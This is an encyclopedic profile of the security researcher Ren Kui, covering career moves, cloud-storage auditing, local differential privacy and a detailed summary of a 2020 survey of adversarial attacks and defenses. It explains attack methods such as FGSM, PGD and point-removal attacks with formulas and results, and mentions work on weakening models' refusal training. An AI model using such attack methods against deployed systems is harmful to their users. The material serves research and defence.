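# Ren Kui: research and positions on AI security and data security

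## Ren Kui's career and fields of work

Ren Kui (任奎), who publishes in English as Kui Ren, is a Chinese computer scientist who works on data security and AI security. After a first degree at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, Ren earned a doctorate in the United States and taught there for about a decade. Ren returned to Zhejiang University in 2018 and later led its cybersecurity school and its computer science college. Since July 2026, Ren has run the daily administration of Hangzhou Dianzi University, also in Hangzhou.

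Data security means keeping data confidential, intact and properly used while others store, share or compute on it. Someone who stores family photographs online, for example, wants strangers kept out, no pictures lost, and the faces used only for purposes people have agreed to. AI security means protecting AI systems against attack, misuse and failure. For instance, a phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner's face should stay locked when a thief holds up a printed photograph of the owner. The two fields overlap because models learn from data, and an attacker who can query a model may be able to work out whose records it was trained on.

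Ren's work matters to AI security mainly because it covers both data security and AI. The data security work includes public auditing, which lets a third party check that a storage provider still holds a file, and local differential privacy, which adds random noise to people's answers before the answers leave their devices. In AI security, Ren co-wrote a survey of adversarial attacks and defenses in 2020 and has since contributed to efforts to make AI systems testable, such as the AIcert platform. Ren has also run large research institutions and sits on national advisory bodies for data. These roles give Ren ways to influence policy that most professors lack.

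### Training and the American years

Ren Kui received a bachelor's degree from Zhejiang University in 1998 and a doctorate from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, in Massachusetts, in 2007. In August 2007 Ren began teaching at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago. Ren then moved to the State University of New York (SUNY) at Buffalo and eventually became SUNY Empire Innovation Professor, a named chair. Most of these dates come from 新浪科技's *计算机专家任奎任杭州电子科技大学副校长* (2026), which the technology desk of the Chinese portal Sina published on July 15, when the Hangzhou Dianzi appointment became public.

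At Buffalo, Ren belonged to the Department of Computer Science and Engineering and directed a laboratory for security and privacy in "ubiquitous" computing, the kind built into phones, sensors and household objects. Ren also received an early-career award from the US National Science Foundation while in America. The University at Buffalo library's archive page, *Kui Ren*, lists a SUNY Chancellor's Award for Excellence in 2018. That same year, Ren became Qiushi Chair Professor at Zhejiang University.

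Four professional societies have elected Ren a fellow: the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in 2016, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2021, the China Computer Federation in 2022 and the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2024. In July 2026, Ren's papers had more than 61,000 citations on Google Scholar and an h-index of 111, meaning 111 of them had at least 111 citations each.

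Searches for these papers also turn up another Kui Ren, an applied mathematician at Columbia University in New York. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the security researcher as *Kui Ren 0001* and the mathematician as *Kui Ren 0002*.

### The school and the laboratory

Zhejiang University set up a cybersecurity research center in 2017, the year before Ren's return, and opened a School of Cyber Science and Technology in 2019 with Ren as dean. An undated Chinese profile by the school from about 2023, *网络空间安全研究中心团队情况介绍表*, divides the school's research into four areas: data security and privacy, software and hardware security, AI security, and network and communications security.

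The school's profile is promotional, and its superlatives call for some skepticism, but it gives an idea of scale. The school counted more than fifty national and provincial projects over three years, including what it called the science ministry's first major research project on AI security. One of its best-known results was that a phone app could eavesdrop on speech without access to the microphone. The accelerometer, the small sensor that detects a phone's movements, also picks up the loudspeaker's vibrations, and apps could read it without the user's permission. According to the school, this line of research, in which Ren's colleague Ba Zhongjie took part, led Google to tighten Android's rules for such sensors.

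The school worked closely with companies from early on. It shared laboratories with Huawei, Alibaba and the payments company Ant Group, and Zhejiang University noted that all three used Ren's research in their products. These ties give researchers real systems to work on, but they also mean that a group that tests AI has partners among the firms that build it, which is relevant when considering the group's own tests. Testing is prominent in the school's plans. The university's *School of Cyber Science and Technology*, a short English page that still names Ren as dean, lists a platform for testing the security of AI data and models first among the research fields.

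The second institution is the State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security, also at Zhejiang University. A state key laboratory is a research center that the Chinese government has selected for national support, and a blockchain is a record of transactions shared among many computers so that no single one can secretly change it. Ren was a deputy director at the time of the Chinese profile. By 2024 Ren was executive deputy director, the deputy who manages the laboratory's operations, and dean of the College of Computer Science and Technology. Black Hat, a well-known series of security conferences, lists both posts in its speaker biography, *Kui Ren*. From then until the summer of 2026, Ren's responsibilities extended well beyond security to teaching and hiring for the whole college.

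### The changes of July 2026

Chen Jiming left the presidency of Hangzhou Dianzi University at the beginning of July 2026 to head Zhejiang University of Technology, as 新浪科技's *陈积明任浙江工业大学校长* (2026) reported on July 8. A week later Hangzhou Dianzi's website listed Ren as a vice president in charge of daily administration, which means Ren directs all of the university's administration without being its president. Ren also oversees development planning and auditing, and is the leadership's contact for the computer science college, the management college and a division for intelligence and computing. Hangzhou Dianzi is a provincial university, strong in electronics and information, that began in 1956 as a finance school for the aviation industry.

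Ren held this post and the two deanships together for two weeks. On July 29, at a staff meeting of Zhejiang University's computer science college, a university official announced that Yin Jianwei was the college's new dean and that the university had relieved Ren of the deanships of both the college and the School of Cyber Science and Technology. The science news site ScienceNet (科学网) reposted the college's own account as *尹建伟任浙江大学计算机学院院长* (2026). Fu Qiang, a deputy secretary of the university's Party committee, attributed the change to the college's needs and thanked Ren. Ren spoke of continuing to work as a professor of the college and a leader of its discipline. Nobody quoted in the account connected the decision with the Hangzhou Dianzi appointment, though the timing makes a connection likely.

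The decision covered only the deanships. It is unclear whether Ren is still executive deputy director of the State Key Laboratory, because 新浪科技 listed that post among those Ren had taken up after 2018 but gave no end date.

Ren still seems to hold the Hangzhou Dianzi post. A provincial notice of August 10, carried in ScienceNet's (科学网) *浙江多所高校人事调整* (2026), made Kong Wanzeng a vice president there as well, but it appointed no president and did not change Ren's position. No later change is publicly known as of early December 2026, though the press has rarely covered the university's leadership.

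Ren is a vice president of Hangzhou Dianzi University, a title easily confused with one at Zhejiang University, which is in the same city. Zhejiang University's *University Leadership* did not list Ren among its vice presidents in March 2026. Guo Wengang became another vice president there in November, according to 科学网's *浙江大学领导班子调整* (2026).

### Fields of work

dblp lists 36 journal articles and 35 conference papers from 2025 with Ren as an author. Nobody does most of the work on that many papers in a year, and Ren's name usually appears near the end of the author list, where computer scientists tend to put the senior people who direct a group. Most of these papers are therefore better evidence of what Ren's group studies than of what Ren personally worked out.

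Some of the group's 2025 papers are about protecting data while it is in use. *BumbleBee*, by Wen-jie Lu, Zhicong Huang and colleagues, presents a framework that lets two parties run a large transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, without revealing their private inputs to each other. Other papers describe attacks. In *Liquid Crystal Mimics Your Heart*, Junhao Wang, Li Lu and colleagues fooled sensors that identify or monitor people by reading the pulse with light. The group also studies the internal networks of cars, cloned voices, cryptocurrency payments and ways to recognize drones by their sound.

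Much of Ren's AI work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong while a person notices nothing unusual. For example, a voice assistant could mistake a faint hiss mixed into a song on the radio for an order to unlock the front door, while people in the room hear only the song. An attacker can produce such an input without editing a file. *MagShadow* (2025), by Ziwei Liu, Feng Lin and colleagues including Ren, demonstrates physical-world attacks of this kind that use electromagnetic signals.

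How alarming an attack is depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. People use an informal threat model when they buy a bicycle lock. A cheap cable is enough to stop a passer-by who wants a ride home, but hardly any lock light enough to carry will stop a thief with a power saw on a quiet street.

Attacks in AI security are most commonly classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. A "white-box" attacker knows the whole model, including the numbers set by training, while a "black-box" attacker sees only its outputs. A defense that works against a black-box attacker may fail immediately against a white-box one, so a claim that a system is secure means little without a stated threat model. Several of the papers on dblp include the threat model in their titles. *BTUAP* (2025), by Jie Wan, Jianhao Fu and colleagues, studies adversarial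 alterations that carry over from one model to another "in the black-box setting". *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), by Yu He, Boheng Li and colleagues, gives the attacker even less information. This attacker tries to find out whether a given text was in the training data, and sees the model's answers but none of the probabilities behind them.

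### Safety, security and the word *anquan*

Ren's Chinese biographies list one of these fields as 人工智能安全, *rengong zhineng anquan*. The first four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the last two, *anquan*, can mean either "safety" or "security". For example, a seat belt is an *anquan* belt in Chinese, and cybersecurity is network *anquan*. Chinese speakers can distinguish the two ideas, but they can use *anquan* without specifying which they mean, while an English translation has to use "safety" or "security".

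The choice between "security" and "safety" matters in English-language debate about AI. "AI security" suggests protection against an adversary who steals a model, poisons its data or tricks it, while "AI safety" usually includes harm that involves no adversary, such as systems escaping human control. A Chinese sentence calling for stronger *rengong zhineng anquan* could be translated either way. English-language readers may conclude from "safety" that Ren shares a worry about losing control of AI, or from "security" that Ren cares only about hackers, but the Chinese sentence alone supports neither conclusion.

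English texts from Ren's own circle do not settle whether *anquan* should be translated as "safety" or "security". Black Hat translated the field as "AI security", which fits the work on attacks well. The School of Cyber Science and Technology has *anquan* in its Chinese name but neither English word in its English name. The group's papers use both words. Xiaohan Yuan, Jinfeng Li and colleagues, including Ren, called *S-Eval* (2025) a "safety evaluation" for large language models. In the same year, Jiawen Zhang, Kejia Chen and colleagues, again including Ren, presented *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* at the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the main conferences on computer security. The paper examines how computational shortcuts can damage the training that developers give models to refuse harmful requests, a subject that an English speaker could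 fairly call either safety or security.

The problems Ren goes on to name are the better guide to translation. "Security" is the right word for forged inputs or stolen data, and "safety" for harmful answers or a system that acts against the people running it. If Ren names neither kind of problem in a speech, any translation is partly a guess, and an argument about Ren's views should not rest on it.

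## Protecting data that others store or collect

A company that stores people's files may hide that it has lost some, and one that collects people's answers may leak them. Ren worked on both problems in the United States, and two papers, from 2010 and 2016, show how mathematics can replace some of the trust people would otherwise have to place in such companies.

### Auditing a file without downloading it

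In 2010, while Ren was teaching in Chicago, Cong Wang, Qian Wang, Ren and Wenjing Lou presented *Privacy-Preserving Public Auditing for Data Storage Security in Cloud Computing* at INFOCOM, a large conference on computer networks. The paper described how an outside auditor could check stored files without learning what was in them. *Secure Cloud Storage Auditing*, a page from UbiSeC, Ren's later laboratory at Buffalo, lists eight papers on cloud storage from 2009 to 2013.

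Suppose a wedding photographer keeps ten years of pictures with a storage company and has no copies at home. The company can save money by discarding files nobody opens and protect its reputation by hiding a loss. The photographer could download everything once a month to check, but that would be slow and expensive. Checking only when a couple asks for their pictures would be too late.

One shortcut is to compute several fingerprints of the file before uploading it, each with its own secret key, and give the keys and fingerprints to an auditor. At each audit, the auditor reveals one key to the company, asks for the matching fingerprint and checks it against the stored one. Each key works only once, because a company that has seen a key can keep the fingerprint and delete the file. An owner who prepared fifty fingerprints would have to download the whole file after the fiftieth audit to compute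 more.

Ren and colleagues' scheme has no such limit. The details below follow the 2013 journal paper by Wang, Chow and colleagues, *Privacy-Preserving Public Auditing for Secure Cloud Storage*, which replaced the 2010 protocol with a stronger one.

The owner cuts the file into blocks and treats each block as a number, mᵢ. The owner also picks a secret number x and computes a tag for every block:

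σᵢ = (H(Wᵢ) · u^mᵢ)^x

Here u is a public value, and H(Wᵢ) is a scrambled version of the file's name and the block's position. H(Wᵢ) stops the company from passing off one block as another. Only someone who knows x can make a valid tag. The owner uploads the blocks with their tags, deletes the local copies of both, and publishes two more values, g and v = g^x, from which nobody can feasibly work out x.

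To audit the file, the auditor picks a random sample of blocks and a random multiplier νᵢ for each. The company's server multiplies each sampled block by its multiplier and adds the results to get μ′ = Σ νᵢmᵢ. It also raises each block's tag to the power of that block's multiplier and multiplies the results to get σ = ∏ σᵢ^νᵢ. The server's answer is always one number and one combined tag, however many blocks the auditor samples.

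The auditor now has to check that the number fits the tag, without knowing x. This is possible because of a function called a pairing, written e, in which an exponent can move from one input to the other: e(a^x, g) = e(a, g^x). If P stands for the combined file positions, ∏ H(Wᵢ)^νᵢ, an honest answer satisfies

e(σ, g) = e(P · u^μ′, v)

If the company has altered a sampled block, μ′ changes and the two sides no longer match. The company cannot prepare answers in advance because it does not know which blocks and multipliers the auditor will choose.

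### How many blocks to check

Checking a sample of a file takes much less work than checking the whole file. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues had already proposed sampling random blocks to test whether a server still held a file.

If 1% of a file's blocks are damaged, the chance that 460 randomly chosen blocks are all undamaged is 0.99^460, or about 1%, so the audit has about a 99% chance of finding the damage. With 300 blocks, the chance is about 95%. Neither figure depends on the size of the file, so the method suits very large files.

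Sampling is much worse at finding small losses. If one block in a million is damaged, an audit of 460 blocks has a 0.046% chance of including it, and a year of daily audits has only about a 15% chance. To protect against such losses, the owner can add redundancy to the file before uploading it, so that a few missing blocks can be rebuilt from the rest.

### Why the answer needs a mask

The scheme described so far has a serious privacy problem, because an auditor who asks about the same blocks often enough can work out what is in them. For example, if a file has two blocks, 7 and 4, and the auditor's multipliers are 1 and 1, the server returns 11. If the multipliers are 2 and 1, it returns 18. The auditor subtracts 11 from 18 and learns that the first block is 7, so the second must be 4. With a sample of 460 blocks, this takes 460 audits of that sample.

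A clinic that hired an auditor to check its patient records would care a great deal about keeping them private. It could encrypt the records before uploading them, but then it would have to protect the keys, and anyone who obtained a key could read the data. Ren and colleagues wanted an audit that kept the contents private whether or not the owner had encrypted them.

Their solution was to have the server add a random number to each answer. The server picks a new secret number r for every audit and computes R = e(u, v)^r. It then puts R through a public scrambling function to get another number, γ. Instead of μ′, it returns

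μ = r + γμ′

together with R and the combined tag. In the two-block example, the auditor now has an extra unknown in every audit. Two audits give two equations with four unknowns, and ten audits give ten equations with twelve. The auditor never has enough equations to solve for the blocks.

The auditor can still check the answer, using this equation:

R · e(σ^γ, g) = e(P^γ · u^μ, v)

The random number r appears on both sides of the equation, inside R on the left and inside μ on the right, so it cancels out without the auditor learning it. Because γ is computed from R, the server must choose r before it knows γ. If it could choose r afterwards, it could pick a value that made a wrong answer look right.

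The mask added very little computing time. Wang and colleagues tested the scheme on a 1-gigabyte file, with an ordinary workstation as the auditor and a rented Amazon server as the storage company. An audit of 460 blocks took the server 335 milliseconds and the auditor 531, compared with 333 and 527 for an earlier scheme that had no mask. The reply grew from 40 bytes to 160.

Preparing the file was far slower. The workstation tagged about 9 kilobytes a second, so a gigabyte would have taken more than a day, and the tags took up as much space as the file. A variant with one tag for every ten pieces of data cut the extra storage to 10% and nearly doubled the tagging speed, but its replies were about nine times as long. The owner does this work only once per file and can spread it over several processors, but the time needed would still have deterred many of the people with the most data to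 protect.

### Attacks on the scheme and limits of auditing

Xu, He and Abraha-Weldemariam (2012), in *Cryptanalysis of Wang's Auditing Protocol for Data Storage Security in Cloud Computing*, found serious flaws in the 2010 protocol and described four attacks, some that a dishonest storage company could carry out and others that an outsider could. Wang and colleagues had called their schemes "provably secure" in 2010, but acknowledged in the 2013 paper that the earlier one only sketched heuristic arguments for its guarantees.

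Ren and colleagues had started on a replacement well before the attacks appeared. By April 2010, a month after the conference, they had posted a rewritten paper with a new co-author, Sherman Chow, and "significantly improved constructions". The 2013 version contains formal proofs. In *On the Security of a Remote Cloud Storage Integrity Checking Protocol*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2019) agree that the 2012 attack does not work against this version, but report that someone able to alter the company's replies in transit to the auditor could hide changes to a file.

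The mask also leaves a smaller privacy gap, which the 2013 paper discusses. An auditor who already suspects what the sampled blocks contain can use the combined tag to test the guess. This is impractical if the file looks like random data, but an auditor who thinks a client has stored one of three known documents could find out which. The paper presents a second protocol that also masks the tag, with slightly more overhead.

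Both protocols assume that the auditor is reliable and does not collude with the storage company. The owner therefore still has to trust the auditor, though an auditor whose business depends on honest reports may be easier to trust than a company reporting its own mistakes.

Auditing also detects loss without preventing it. A failed audit can help the photographer complain to the company, move the remaining files and perhaps win a lawsuit, but it does not bring the lost pictures back. Files that must not be lost need a second copy somewhere else.

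ZJU ICSR, Zhejiang University's cybersecurity research center, lists a 2020 INFOCOM Test of Time award for a paper from Ren's circle but does not name the paper. The award may not be for the auditing scheme, because Ren had other papers at the 2010 conference, including one on controlling access to cloud data. It is therefore not good evidence of the scheme's influence.

### Learning about a crowd without learning about a person

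Data collected for statistics can contain errors and still be useful, whereas an audited file must stay exactly as its owner left it. For example, a company can closely estimate how many of its users have a certain app even if many of the individual answers are wrong. Local differential privacy relies on this and deliberately makes individual answers unreliable.

Its simplest form is randomized response, which survey researchers used long before smartphones. *Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Problem*, from CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University, illustrates it with a person who tosses a coin before answering an embarrassing question.

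Suppose an employer asks its staff whether they have ever padded an expense claim. Each person secretly uses a random device that makes them answer truthfully with probability 0.75 and give the opposite answer otherwise. If 40% say yes, the employer can estimate the share who have padded a claim. Even if nobody had, about 25% would say yes, and each percentage point of staff who had would add half a point to that. The estimate is therefore (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5 = 30%.

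The employer learns much less about any one person. Before the survey, it might have put the chance that an employee was a padder at 30%. If that employee says yes, the chance rises to about 56%, which is still too uncertain to justify firing them.

The formal guarantee limits how much any answer can reveal. A randomizing procedure A satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every two true values v and v′ and every possible answer y,

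Pr[A(v) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(v′) = y]

In this formula, e is the number 2.718..., not the pairing from the auditing scheme. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and at ε = 0 the answer does not depend on the truth. In the survey, a padder is three times as likely to say yes as an honest employee (0.75 against 0.25), so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1.

The noise makes the estimate less accurate. In a survey of 1,000 people with a true rate of 30%, sampling error is typically about 1.4 percentage points if everyone answers truthfully and 3.1 points with randomized response. The employer would need about 4.6 times as many people to get the same accuracy. A technology company with millions of users can easily survey that many more people, but a town council surveying 200 residents probably cannot.

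### Finding common items in 2016

By 2016 Ren was at Buffalo and working on a harder version of this problem. In *Heavy hitter estimation over set-valued data with local differential privacy*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2016) looked for "heavy hitters", the items that the most people have, when each person holds a whole set of items, such as the apps on a phone or the products in a shopping basket. Most earlier methods assumed each person held a fixed list of numbers or categories and the collector wanted only simple counts or averages. Ren was the last of the paper's six authors, and it appeared at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, one of the field's main conferences.

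Sets are harder because each answer a person gives uses up some of their privacy budget, ε, so someone who answers ten questions has to divide ε among them. If the staff in the expenses survey answered ten such questions with the same total ε, each answer would be truthful only about 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. With 1,000 people, the typical error for each question would be about 29 percentage points, which would make the survey useless.

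The collector can reduce the error by asking each person only one of the ten questions, chosen at random, so that each answer gets the whole budget. The typical error then falls, but only to about 10 points, because just around 100 people answer each question. An app store has far more than ten apps, so asking each user about only one would leave very few answers per app, even with a huge number of users.

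Qin and colleagues addressed this with a two-phase method called LDPMiner. In the first phase, people's devices use part of their privacy budget to send noisy reports about all possible items, from which the collector draws up a short list of candidates. In the second phase, the devices use the rest of the budget to report on those candidates alone.

A simplified example shows why splitting the budget can be worthwhile. Suppose each phone has 100 apps and reports on one at random. The collector has to multiply its counts by 100 to account for the apps left out, which also multiplies the noise by 100. If only ten candidates remain, the collector multiplies by ten instead. Using half the budget for this second phase roughly doubles the noise in each report, but the multiplier is a tenth as large, so the final counts are about five times as accurate.

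The method depends heavily on the first phase, because a popular item left off the short list is not considered again. It works for finding popular apps but cannot detect rare items, such as a new piece of malware on a few hundred phones. Even if a million people each answered a single question about one app, with the same level of noise as in the expenses survey, the typical error would be nearly 900 people, which is too large to detect an app with 500 users.

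Local noise also protects the company that collects the data. Since the company never receives the true answers, neither a thief who breaks into its database nor a dishonest employee can steal them. In an ordinary survey, people have to trust the company's security for as long as it keeps their answers.

Other researchers later tried to reduce the loss of accuracy. *Locally Private Set-Valued Data Analyses* describes existing methods for set-valued data as "sub-optimal" in usefulness and demanding in computation and communication, and proposes a more efficient one.

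### From stored files to trained models

Zhan Qin, the first author of the 2016 paper, still works with Ren, and some of their recent research concerns data that people give repeatedly. If the employer asked its expenses question every day for a month, with new noise each time, it could assume each person's more frequent answer was true and be right more than 99% of the time. *SPAS* (2025), by Xiaochen Li, Tianyu Li and colleagues including Qin and Ren, is about publishing statistics from data streams under a form of privacy that covers any run of consecutive time steps up to a chosen length.

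Generative AI raises a different problem, the subject of *Rethinking Data Protection in the (Generative) Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025), by Yiming Li, Shuo Shao and colleagues, again including Qin and Ren. A company that trains a language model on customers' emails can later delete every email from its servers, but what the model learned from them remains. The model has no separate block for each email that an auditor could sample or the company could erase.

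Researchers call the attempt to remove such traces "unlearning", and dblp lists several papers on it from Ren's group. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, by Jiacheng Du, Zhibo Wang and colleagues, appeared in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025), by Ke Miao, Yuke Hu and colleagues, examines how to measure whether unlearning has worked.

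## The 2020 survey of adversarial attacks and defenses

A model with well-protected training data can still fail when someone tampers with its inputs. By 2020 researchers had proposed many ways to do this, along with defenses that often failed soon after publication. That year Ren, Tianhang Zheng, Zhan Qin and Xue Liu published the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* in the journal *Engineering*. They reviewed the best-known attacks, assessed how well the defenses worked and identified the problems they considered unsolved. Ant Financial, which later became Ant Group, supported the work.

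The survey sorts attacks into white-box, gray-box and black-box. A gray-box attacker knows the network's architecture but not its weights. A black-box attacker can query the model, train a substitute on its outputs and attack the substitute. This often works against the original model because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models.

Attacks also differ in the distance used to measure the size of a change. The L0 distance counts the altered pixels, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A small sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels a lot, so its L0 distance is small and its L∞ distance is large. Faint noise over the whole picture has a large L0 distance and a small L∞ distance.

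### From one step to many

The simplest attack in the survey is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. It computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y; θ))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, and the sign function keeps only the sign of that effect. Every pixel's value therefore changes by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

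A linear model shows why this is so effective. Suppose the model has to tell a handwritten 3 from an 8 in a 28-by-28-pixel image. It multiplies each of the 784 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results. A positive sum means 3 and a negative sum means 8.

An image of a 3 scores +2. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.1, assuming every pixel can change by that much. Each change lowers the score by only 0.005, but together they lower it by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92, to −1.92, and the model classifies the image as an 8.

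Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.14. A model can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail under attack. Larger images can be easier to attack. With four times as many pixels and weights of the same size, an attack would need only a quarter of the change per pixel to shift the score by the same amount.

In a linear model the best direction for each pixel never changes, so one step is enough. In a deep network it changes as the image does, and a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats FGSM in smaller steps of size α:

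xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y; θ)))

After each step, Proj pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the valid range. Attackers often run PGD from several random starting points because a single run may get stuck.

Ren and colleagues also cover attacks on speech recognition, text classifiers, 3D scanning and game-playing systems, as well as attacks that use physical objects. In one physical attack, researchers printed patterned eyeglass frames that made a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Physical attacks are harder because blur, noise and image compression can ruin more than 80% of adversarial examples made on a computer. To counter this, attackers use "expectation over transformation", which averages the gradient over many randomly altered copies of the image so that the attack works on most of them.

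### Two attacks by Ren and coauthors

Two of the attacks in the survey came from Ren's own collaborations, with Tianhang Zheng as first author. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, tried to improve on PGD, which attacks each image separately. Their method, DAA, looks for a whole distribution of altered images, μ, that maximizes

E(μ) = average loss + c · KL(μ‖p)

The second term measures how far the altered images, as a group, have moved from the original data distribution, p, and c sets the term's weight. In practice, DAA alters 100 to 200 images at a time, and each image's next step depends partly on the gradients of similar images in the batch. With c = 0 or a batch of one image, DAA is the same as PGD.

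The team tested DAA in a white-box setting on adversarially trained models. One was the digit classifier from *mnist challenge* (2017), a public contest in which an MIT laboratory invited others to break its model. With 50 random starts and changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, PGD cut the model's accuracy to 89.49% and DAA cut it to 88.79%, a difference of 70 errors on the 10,000 test digits. The difference was larger on pictures of clothing, where accuracy fell to 68.54% under PGD and 65.70% under DAA.

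On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten categories, DAA was barely more effective than PGD. Accuracy was 45.09% under PGD and 44.98% under DAA, a difference of 11 images in 10,000. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the photographs were too varied for their samples to represent the data well. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they reported that DAA cut accuracy to 16.43%. They compared this with about 70% under a one-step attack, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from DAA's new idea and how much from taking 50 steps.

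DAA ranked first on the MIT laboratory's white-box leaderboards in 2018. By the time of the survey it was second, although Ren and colleagues also called it the strongest current attack. In the experiments, DAA was only a small improvement on PGD.

In the other study, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, removed data instead of altering it. A point cloud is a set of points in space, such as a laser scanner records from the surface of a parked car. The team, with Ren as last author, wanted to know which points a classifier relies on. Testing every combination of points would take far too long, so they estimated the effect of removing a point from the effect of sliding it toward the object's center, where it says little about shape. If r is the point's distance from the center, its score is

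s = −(∂L/∂r) · r²

A single backward pass through the network scores all the points. The team removed the five highest-scoring points, recalculated the scores and repeated this until 200 of the 1,024 points were gone. They tested three networks on 3D digits (3D-MNIST) and on computer models of 40 kinds of object (ModelNet40).

| Network | Digits, random removal | Digits, highest scores removed | Objects, random removal | Objects, highest scores removed |
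|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 94–95% | 49.2% | 87–89% | 44.3% |
| PointNet++ | 95–96% | 59.5% | 88–90% | 58.5% |
| DGCNN | 96–97% | 76.4% | 89–91% | 64.2% |

The random-removal columns give the range of accuracy as the number of missing points rose to 200. Random losses hardly affected the networks' accuracy, but it depended heavily on particular points. Removing points chosen using PointNet also caused many errors in the other two networks, so an attacker would not always need to know the exact model.

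Some of these errors are hard to attribute to flaws in the networks, because people also mistook several of the reduced clouds for other objects, and a lamp without its base may not look like a lamp. The study is therefore better evidence of what the networks rely on than of an attack that nobody would notice.

### Training against the attack

Ren and colleagues considered adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made against it, the most effective defense overall. It is a min-max problem:

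min over θ of [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) < η of L(x′, y; θ) ]

The inner part finds x′, the most damaging version of each image within an allowed distance η of the original. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimize the loss on x′. As the model improves, the old adversarial examples stop working, so training has to produce new ones.

In the linear example, the worst case is easy to calculate because the attacker can always lower the score by 0.1 times the total size of the weights, or 3.92. The model can become more robust by scoring correct answers above 3.92 or by using smaller weights. The worst case is harder to calculate for a deep network, so developers approximate it with an attack.

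The attack used to generate training examples greatly affects how well a model resists attacks. In an early experiment, training with FGSM examples cut a model's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but attacks with several steps still succeeded. Models trained with PGD did much better. According to the survey, even DAA lowered their accuracy only to 88.56% on the MNIST digits and 44.71% on CIFAR-10.

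PGD training is slow because each step of the attack takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step. With ten attack steps, training takes roughly eleven times as long. In the survey's example, a simplified network for CIFAR-10 took about three days to train on one graphics processor. The winner of a 2018 defense competition on ImageNet took 52 hours to train on 128 processors.

The protection is also narrow. A model trained against small L∞ changes may still fail when the attacker changes a few pixels a lot.

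### Cheaper defenses and proofs

Randomization tries to turn a carefully aimed change into harmless noise. One defense resized each image at random and added a border of random width before classifying it. It came second in a 2017 competition with black-box attackers. It takes almost no extra computing, but a white-box attacker who averaged the gradient over 30 random versions of each image cut its accuracy to zero, with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. (Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so this means 8 levels of brightness.)

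Denoising tries to remove the attacker's changes from the image or from the network's internal representation of it. The winner of the same competition used this approach, but a white-box attack also reduced its accuracy to zero, with changes half as large. Another denoising method, combined with PGD training, seemed to do better, but it raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points over PGD training alone.

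Many defenses failed because they hid the gradient or made it unreliable, which stopped existing attacks without making the model robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner approximated the missing gradients and broke seven of nine defenses from a single 2018 conference.

Provable defenses avoid this problem by guaranteeing a minimum accuracy against every attack within a set limit. In the linear example, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can flip a score above 3.92. For a deep network, researchers have to estimate the range of possible outputs, and the estimates become too loose or require too much computation as networks grow.

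The provable defenses in the survey were improving quickly, but their guarantees covered only small changes to an image. For images of digits and changes of up to 0.1, one method guaranteed an error rate of at most 35%, and later work lowered that limit to 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, the lowest guaranteed limit was 36.4%, for changes of up to 2/255, a quarter of the size usually tested. Ren and colleagues concluded that provable defenses were far from accurate or efficient enough for practical use.

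### Open problems and later evidence

The survey ends with three open problems. The first is why adversarial examples exist. Early researchers blamed network designs and training methods, while later researchers pointed to the geometry of high-dimensional data and a shortage of training data. The second is whether a model can learn one decision boundary that resists every kind of small change, to which Ren and colleagues answered "no" for the time being. The third is the lack of a defense that is both effective against white-box attackers and computationally efficient.

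Their preference for adversarial training has held up well. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analyzed the 186 adversarially trained image classifiers on RobustBench, a public ranking. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack, compared with 44.71% in the survey for changes of the same size. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks, so an easier test does not explain the improvement. But the model is still far from secure, since it misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack, and these are small pictures in only ten categories. On ImageNet, 30 models average only 46.69%, even though the changes are half as large.

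Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images, a drawback the survey hardly considered. The same CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6% of these images right, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. The CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or similar design. An ordinary model would be better for an app that sorts holiday photographs, which few people have any reason to attack.

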